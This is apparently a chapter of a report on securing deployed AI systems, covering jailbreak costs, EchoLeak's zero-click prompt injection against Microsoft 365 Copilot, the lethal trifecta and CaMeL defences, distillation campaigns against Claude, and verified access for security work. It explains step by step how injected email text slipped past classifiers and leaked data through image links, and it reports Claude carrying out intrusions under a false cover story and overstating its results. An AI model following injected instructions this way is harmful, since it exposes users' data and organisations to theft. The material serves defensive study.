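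AISI's red team measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests of a given kind. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, reports that in some cases this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though the team still broke every system it tested. For one model, it took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get other harmful content, because companies had concentrated their efforts on a few dangerous subjects. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Most people would need longer than these specialists.

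In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI put a price on the same task. It built a program that combined known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

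| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's program. An expert would probably find more successful attacks, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. The two figures of $14,000 therefore apply to one method of attack, and another could cost less.

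Layers of defence also raise the skill an attacker needs. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day hacking contest held in September 2025. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, which had a simple safeguard, but only about 34% solved the last one, where they had to get past several defences in turn.

### Measuring the cost and limiting the damage

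The tests don't prove that every system can be broken. Nasr and colleagues chose which defences to attack and left out the designs most likely to withstand attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of its four models. The evidence is much stronger that the effort an attack takes varies by a factor of more than 100 between models on sale at the same time.

To estimate that effort, a deployer needs results from people or programs that adapted their attacks to the defence, with the number of attempts, the time and the money they used. It cannot estimate the effort from a model's general ability. Davies found that scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. It also cannot rely on the developer's own figures if they come from a fixed list of attacks, as the 12 retested defences show. Results from adaptive attacks also go out of date.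 Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

A test also has to measure the effort needed for the attack the deployer faces. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a weapon because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. A refund request is normal text, and whether the shop should pay depends on who sent it and what they bought. Anthropic's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would protect the refund tool. Many of the injections that got past the filters in the 2025 tests looked like routine office notes.

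The argument from attackability still holds, except that a deployer need not assume all defences are equally useless. It makes sense to pay for a model that takes 139 attempts to break instead of 8. But an attack that works can be reused, so even one that took many attempts to find may be profitable if each use brings in a large refund. Denying the assistant access to the refund tool while it reads a stranger's email prevents that loss, however many attempts the attacker makes.

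## EchoLeak: an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Only a customer's own employees can use it. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could still steal internal data through it by sending an employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

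*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account by the people who found the vulnerability. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses public material about the attack but does not reproduce the attack.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches everything that employee can open, including email, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and a language model writes the answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider who cannot question Copilot can still email the employee, which puts text in the mailbox Copilot searches.

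Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. Ravia's team got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning an AI. Such phrasing is hard to detect because ordinary business email is full of instructions.

Copilot also had to retrieve the email when an employee asked a question. Search systems of this kind often turn each passage into a point in a mathematical space, where passages on similar subjects lie close together, and retrieve the passages nearest to the question. An email about one subject would rarely be retrieved, so Ravia's team wrote a long one covering many subjects that employees ask about, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated the instructions under each. The team did not know how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

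*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. In Ravia's account, however, the attack starts only when the employee asks Copilot something, so "zero-click" means that the victim does nothing unusual.

Once the email was in the prompt with the employee's own material, its instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there. That could come from the chat history, any document Copilot had retrieved, or details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets a model to use data that the text's author has no right to see. None of the checks Ravia describes separated an outsider's text from internal data.

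To get the data out of the company, Ravia's team had the model include in its answer a link to their server, with the stolen data in the address. A reviewer who looked only at Copilot's tools would have missed this route, because Copilot could not send email. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

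An employee would still have had to click the link. The team avoided this by having the model insert an image instead, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page. Microsoft had limited the browser to images from a list of approved domains. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and some of these would fetch content from other addresses. One, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, required no action by the employee and passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

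Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the attack. The team added an instruction not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model didn't mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on June 11, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Gruss considered five months very long for such a fix. He thought it took that long partly because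 Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

In GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and NIST scored it at 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy and needed no account or user action. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data.

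No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the same. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves because the attack hid its source. Microsoft was better able to look for signs of it because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

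Researchers had already shown similar leaks in a dozen products before EchoLeak (Willison, 2025), so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known prompt injection that could extract data from a working product. In most of the earlier cases, according to Ravia, the victim had to direct the assistant to a malicious document, or the attacker could extract only certain kinds of data.

### A deputy that cannot tell who is asking

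Microsoft could repair the link filter and close the route through Teams, but the underlying cause is harder to remove because a language model has no equivalent of a database's parameterised query. In such a query, the programmer writes a command with a gap and fills the gap separately.

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV. If the applicant hides an instruction to approve the CV, the model may follow it. David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

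A confused deputy is a program that uses its powers for someone who lacks them. Ordinary software can avoid this by checking who made each request. A language model cannot do so reliably, because it receives the employee's question and the outsider's email as a single piece of text.

The Slack agents in Beede's exercise had wider permissions than the employees who used them, but Copilot had only the permissions of the employee asking the question. It read only files that this employee could open, so an ordinary permission check would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that an agent's valid credential does not show which actions are authorised, so a security team also has to check on whose behalf the agent is acting.

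David C advises deployers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. Deployers should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. Logging may help less with a product like Copilot, because an attacker who subscribes to it can practise on their own account, as Skylight did with its copy of Cylance. The victim's logs may then show only the finished attack.

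David C suggests that a language model may not be a good fit for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable. David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Developers built databases into websites long before most of them had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to make defaults safer.

### Three rules for limiting the damage

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The sender of the EchoLeak email had no right to read any internal file, so under this rule Copilot should have had no access to internal files while processing that email.

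Before each answer, Copilot would have to choose between outsiders' email and internal files and leave the other out, because if the files are already in the prompt when the email arrives, it is too late to withdraw access to them. Reddy and Gujral propose a similar separation, with internal sources as the default and outside ones used only at the user's request. They write that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but their summary table lists a measure of this kind as failing to stop the leak. The claim in the text is more convincing than the table, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer.

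In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker may have written
- a way to send information out

Copilot had all three, though Microsoft had tried to block the third. Removing any one would have stopped the theft. An attacker has nothing to steal if Copilot cannot read internal data, no way to give it malicious instructions if it cannot read outsiders' email, and no way to get the data out if its answers cannot load or link to anything outside the company. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves.

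The trifecta is about data theft, but a stranger who gets the online shop's assistant to pay a refund has done damage without stealing any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover such cases. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
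- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does. Copilot could follow this rule in three ways. It could read email only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without company data, which removes B but also most of the reason for using Copilot. Or it could need approval to send anything out, which removes C. The shop's assistant has all three properties whenever it reads a stranger's email with the refund tool available.

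An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The switch must go only one way, because instructions the agent picked up on the internet are still in its prompt. Meta warns that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a request without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent the agent from giving wrong information.

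### Enforcing the limits in code

A deployer can't enforce these rules by adding them to the system prompt, since an injection may override it. The software around the model has to do it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

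| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
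| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Alter the text that the reading model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Alter the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the choice of action, but not the reply |

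The plan-then-execute designs that Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests prevent an email from adding a refund to the plan. They would not have stopped EchoLeak on their own, because Copilot used only the tools it had planned to use, and the text of its answer leaked the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also require that an agent's output contain nothing that could leak data, such as an embedded link.

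CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. As TechSpot explains, a privileged model plans the task without seeing any email or document, and a quarantined model reads them but has no tools. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs this program tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after two and a half years with little progress towards a robust solution.

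Suppose an employee asks such a system about the status of a project. The privileged model receives only the question and writes a program that searches email and files, has the quarantined model summarise the results, and displays the summary. The quarantined model may follow instructions in the malicious email and add an image address containing a secret. But the software has recorded that the summary draws on both an outsider's email and internal files, so a policy can stop the browser from making any request outside the company that the summary triggers. This works only if the deployer has written such a policy. If the policy allows every answer to be displayed unchecked, the browser will send the secret outside the company when it loads the image.

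### What the limits cost

Several groups have measured how many tasks CaMeL still completes on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar result. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security policies switched on. The paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many, about the same number as CaMeL without policies. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the policies, not from dividing the work between two models. TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, completed 15 of 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers observed that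 many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* does better because it allows "endorsement", a controlled exception that lets a program treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. This lets the agent complete many tasks it would otherwise fail, but makes it less secure. Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a competitor to CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's published code to its test, so the exact figures may understate CaMeL's performance. In both, however, CaMeL completes only about a third of the tasks with its policies on.

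CaMeL also requires the privileged model to write its program before it sees any results, so the model must know in advance what form each tool's output will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. Its authors regard adding it as a modest, one-time job. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The researchers then added a second check, which raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent, but some attacks still worked, including fake cookie banners and images with altered pixels.

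People often want an assistant to do the tasks that these rules forbid. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to answer an email by finding the information the sender wants in the user's recent messages. To do this, the assistant has to read an outsider's text, search private mail and write to the outsider. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background work that requests for approval would disrupt.

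Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should rarely depend on what an outsider has written. In most cases, therefore, fixing a sufficiently flexible plan in advance would make the assistant only slightly less useful. Such a plan protects the choice of actions but not the content of the messages, where a secret could still be hidden.

Human approval would preserve more of the assistant's abilities, but people are poor at it. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session they received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of these commands. In a separate evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with auto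 mode on. Even if the attempts were independent, this shows only that the success rate was probably below about 0.4%, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, agrees that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent tests. He doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package presented as a normal part of setting up a project. He thinks that, of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send information out is the easiest to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. This argument fits Copilot well because an employee who wants a project summary rarely needs it to load an image from an unknown server.

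OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. An injection can still make an answer wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to receive stolen data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting was not for everyone, but that losing some functions was worthwhile for people at higher risk. A company could apply strict limits to staff who handle confidential files and looser ones to others.

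### Ways out that stayed open

Two flaws that Willison described in 2026 show how hard it is to close every route by which an attacker can get data out. He reports no theft from a real user in either case.

In May 2026, another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, had a problem much like EchoLeak a year earlier. Its agents needed approval for some actions but could email the user's own inbox without it. These emails could leak data even though they went to the user, because they could contain external images that sent data to an attacker when the user opened the message. The data could include OneDrive download links that work without a login, which would have let the attacker fetch the files.

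In July, Ayush Paul showed how to get personal details out of Anthropic's Claude, which keeps memories of earlier conversations. Claude's web tool could open only addresses from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched, so the model could not make up an address. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message saying that AI assistants had to identify their user by following the links. Claude followed them one letter at a time, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer in the site's server log. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

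In both cases, the developers had limited the agent's ability to communicate but left open a route they considered harmless. A deployer that relies on blocking outbound communication should therefore test everything that can cause a network request, including images, link previews and messages to the user. It should also check whether any approved service forwards requests to other addresses.

The online shop cannot rely on this measure alone, because its assistant has to reply to the people who write to it. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to look up another customer's order, its reply discloses that order to the stranger. The shop therefore has to limit what the assistant can read. Ordinary code should confirm the sender's identity and then give the assistant only that customer's orders. This limit hardly makes the assistant less useful, since it doesn't need other customers' orders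 to answer the sender.

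## Anthropic's account holders: copying campaigns and verified access

Checking a sender's identity keeps one customer from reaching another's orders, but it doesn't stop someone from signing up to misuse the service. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through subscriptions and an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. On February 23, 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using this access to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

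### How to copy a model through its answers

The companies allegedly used distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic complains that competitors distilled its models in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

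A copier can work in three steps:

1. Write thousands of prompts that exercise one skill, such as repairing faulty code.
2. Send them to the teacher, store the answers and discard the bad ones, for instance code that fails its tests.
3. Train the student to predict each stored answer, one token at a time.

For a prompt $x$ and a stored answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training in step 3 lowers

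$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The copier never sees the teacher's parameters. The copied model behaves like the teacher on the kinds of tasks the copier asked about, but perhaps not on others.

The three companies wanted different things from Claude, according to Anthropic:

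| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gives the student model worked examples instead of bare results. The grading was for reinforcement learning, a different kind of training in which the student generates its own answers and training reinforces those the teacher model grades well. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

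A rough price estimate shows why these companies might disagree with Raff and colleagues, who judged that copying a model is rarely worth the effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later, more capable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 16.55 million exchanges with 1,000 tokens in each direction would cost about $800,000. Agents' exchanges are often much longer, but exchanges ten times as long would still cost only about $8 million. The copier also has to pay to train the student model.

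### Why a limit per account fails

The three counts add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges each. The remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600.

Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted. If it had limited each account to 100 exchanges a day, the 24,000 accounts could have made 2.4 million exchanges a day and finished in a week. Stretching the campaigns over a year would have required a limit below two exchanges a day per account, which no paying customer would accept.

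Banning accounts one at a time does not help much, because resellers replace each banned account with a new one. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, so the companies went through these resellers, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

### Linking accounts by their behaviour

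Anthropic therefore looked for things that accounts had in common, much as Facebook did with its checks for automation and fake accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's activity to particular researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

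The content of the prompts also linked the accounts. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might write. If 300 accounts send 30,000 variations of it, each sends an average of only 100, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares the accounts.

A single shared feature proves little, since students at one university may share an IP address and one company card may pay for many employees' accounts. Several unrelated shared features are much stronger evidence. Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, but it describes its evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly or to media enquiries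 when TechInformed reported the accusations.

A later joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) makes similar accusations on behalf of the US government against the same three companies, and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes resellers called "transfer stations" that get round regional restrictions, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released after that period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector relies on distillation.

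The February measures did not end the copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ThePrint reports that these included campaigns by seven Chinese companies, the largest by operators linked to Alibaba. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's article, the Alibaba-linked campaign made 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total. The attackers reportedly used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, and also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, which does not require an account.

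### Account holders who attack other people

Copying a model harms its owner, but account holders can also use the model to harm others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the users told Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

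Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that Anthropic updated its detection systems and built new classifiers to recognise this kind of misuse.

Some security researchers were unimpressed by the evidence. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file signatures that other companies could use to search their own networks for the same attackers. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company acknowledged that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 has since made it much more plausible that agents can do most of the work in such an attack.

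The users' cover story worked because Claude could not check it. A real security firm would have made the same requests in the same words, so a filter that checks only the request must either block both groups or allow both. A company can tell them apart only if it knows who is asking.

### What verification unlocks

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026. Fable is available to any paying customer, but its safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker Claude models. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

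For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools |
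| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and research into new flaws |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes its planned work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must show that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as professional certificates. The company must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its testers' devices and network connections. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together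 with the US government. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its abilities and its intended use.

Approval loosens the safeguards but does not remove them. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and keeps its biology safeguards in place for security users. It offers Mythos 5.2 in all three of its tiers, with safeguards that depend on the tier. OpenAI's lowest tier, Blue, reduces refusals on some models but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

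OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available through the higher Red tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests, so the percentages don't indicate how the models would handle ordinary security work, but they show that nearly all the additional risk lies in Red accounts.

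### If someone steals a verified account

A thief who takes over a verified account also gains the trust its owner earned. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how criminals hijack and resell AI accounts. One victim found a bill for $25,000, and another organisation incurred nearly $1 million in charges before it contained the fraud.

A strong login is only part of the protection. After a user logs in, the service issues a session token, which the user's software sends with every later request. Gizmodo explains that anyone who copies the token can use the account until the token expires, without the password or the second login step. API keys carry the same risk, often for much longer.

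OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key since September 2026. Members without one go back to the default level of access, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The key prevents a phishing site from capturing the login but does not protect a token copied after login. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, OpenAI therefore also checks that API requests come from an approved network address, so a thief with a copied token would have to send requests through the customer's own network.

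Anthropic limits how long a stolen API key works. Under Defense Access, keys expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 the tier will not allow them. Customers in the higher tiers must already switch them off in Anthropic's developer console. Anthropic keeps data on members' use by default to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time.

Outsiders may also get in without stealing an approved customer's account. In April 2026, a small group reached Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced the programme for it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address and went through a contractor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a contractor, and the group based its guess on leaked information about Anthropic's past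 practices. Stricter vetting of customers would not have stopped this group. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of damage to its core systems.

### Objections to identity checks

TechRadar reports that some users worry about what will happen to their passports and photographs. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a specialist company, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and does not train models on them. Anthropic will still hand over data if a valid legal order requires it. The check applies to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. These promises reduce the privacy risk, but stored identity documents remain an attractive target for thieves.

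The selfie is not strong proof either, because the tax fraudsters in Shanghai passed a similar check with bought photographs and a modified phone. An entry in a professional register or a history of published security work is harder to fake, but it takes longer to check and favours people who already have a reputation.

That makes work harder for small-scale researchers. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, although a researcher working alone may need to develop an attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's August announcement offered Red access to approved individuals, but by the end of November only organisations could apply, with a few exceptions. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also says that the company may refuse an organisation because of where it operates or whom it serves, however honest it is.

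Defense Access, the lower tier, is quick to join. An independent researcher reports in AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved their application within three hours. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

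Safeguards against misuse can also block customers who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models. Verification is meant to solve this, though Anthropic warns that some permitted work will be blocked even for approved users.

Searching for copiers creates a similar problem because they are so few. Suppose a service has 5 million genuine accounts and 24,000 copiers' accounts. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts would flag 21,600 copiers and 50,000 genuine customers, so about seven in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. The company should look for further evidence before banning anyone, and offer an appeal, as Anthropic does. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive.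 This is riskier than a ban because wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing they had anything to appeal.

Account checks cannot control who uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. A user can run it privately and train away its refusals. If a company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, people whom Anthropic would never approve can use some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

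OpenAI replies that defenders have a limited time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. Verified access gives defenders a head start only while the restricted models are ahead of the open ones. Detecting copiers may lengthen that period, but open-weight developers also make progress of their own. An online shop therefore cannot assume that an attacker has only the abilities that AI companies allow the public.

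### What an ordinary deployer can afford

The shop does not need passports to answer questions about deliveries. Collecting them would cost money, drive customers away and give thieves something new to steal. It can copy cheaper parts of what Anthropic and OpenAI do:

- Count requests and refunds by payment card, delivery address and device as well as by account. Families share addresses, so a high count should lead to a review, not an automatic ban.
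- Limit the total the assistant can refund in a day across all accounts. An attacker with thousands of accounts cannot get round this limit. Once the shop reaches it, staff approve further refunds, so that an attacker who uses up the limit only delays genuine customers.
- Look for the warning signs the US agencies list, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or usage out of proportion to what the customer pays.
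- Hold back free credit until a customer has a payment history. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that resellers exploit sign-up bonuses and credits for startups.

The shop can do most of this with only the records it already keeps and a few database queries. Comparing the wording of prompts across accounts takes more work, and a shop whose assistant discusses only its own orders has little that anyone would want to copy.

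A thief could also run up a bill on the shop's account with the company whose model it rents. The shop should set a spending limit, require a second login step for administrators and replace its API keys regularly. Each program should have its own key, so that staff can cancel a stolen one without shutting down the other programs.

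## The Binance theft: an internal AI tool in an attacker's hands

An attacker who takes over an employee's computer can often use the company's internal software as well. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They used one of Binance's internal AI tools during the attack.

Most of the public information comes from the initial report that Binance (2026) published on November 3. Anyone can check the transfers on public blockchains. Binance's account of what happened inside the company has not yet been independently confirmed, although it has hired outside security firms to review the findings.

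### From a job interview to the wallets

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What Binance noticed |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got malware onto the computer of Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets | Detected it, replaced the computer and changed the credentials |
| September | Got Engineer B to download malicious code during a fake job application | Nothing, because its security software missed the malware |
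| October 20 | Used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers | No detection reported |
| October 29 | Started the theft from the second developer's computer with the first developer's credentials | An alert about large transfers, after the first ones had gone through |

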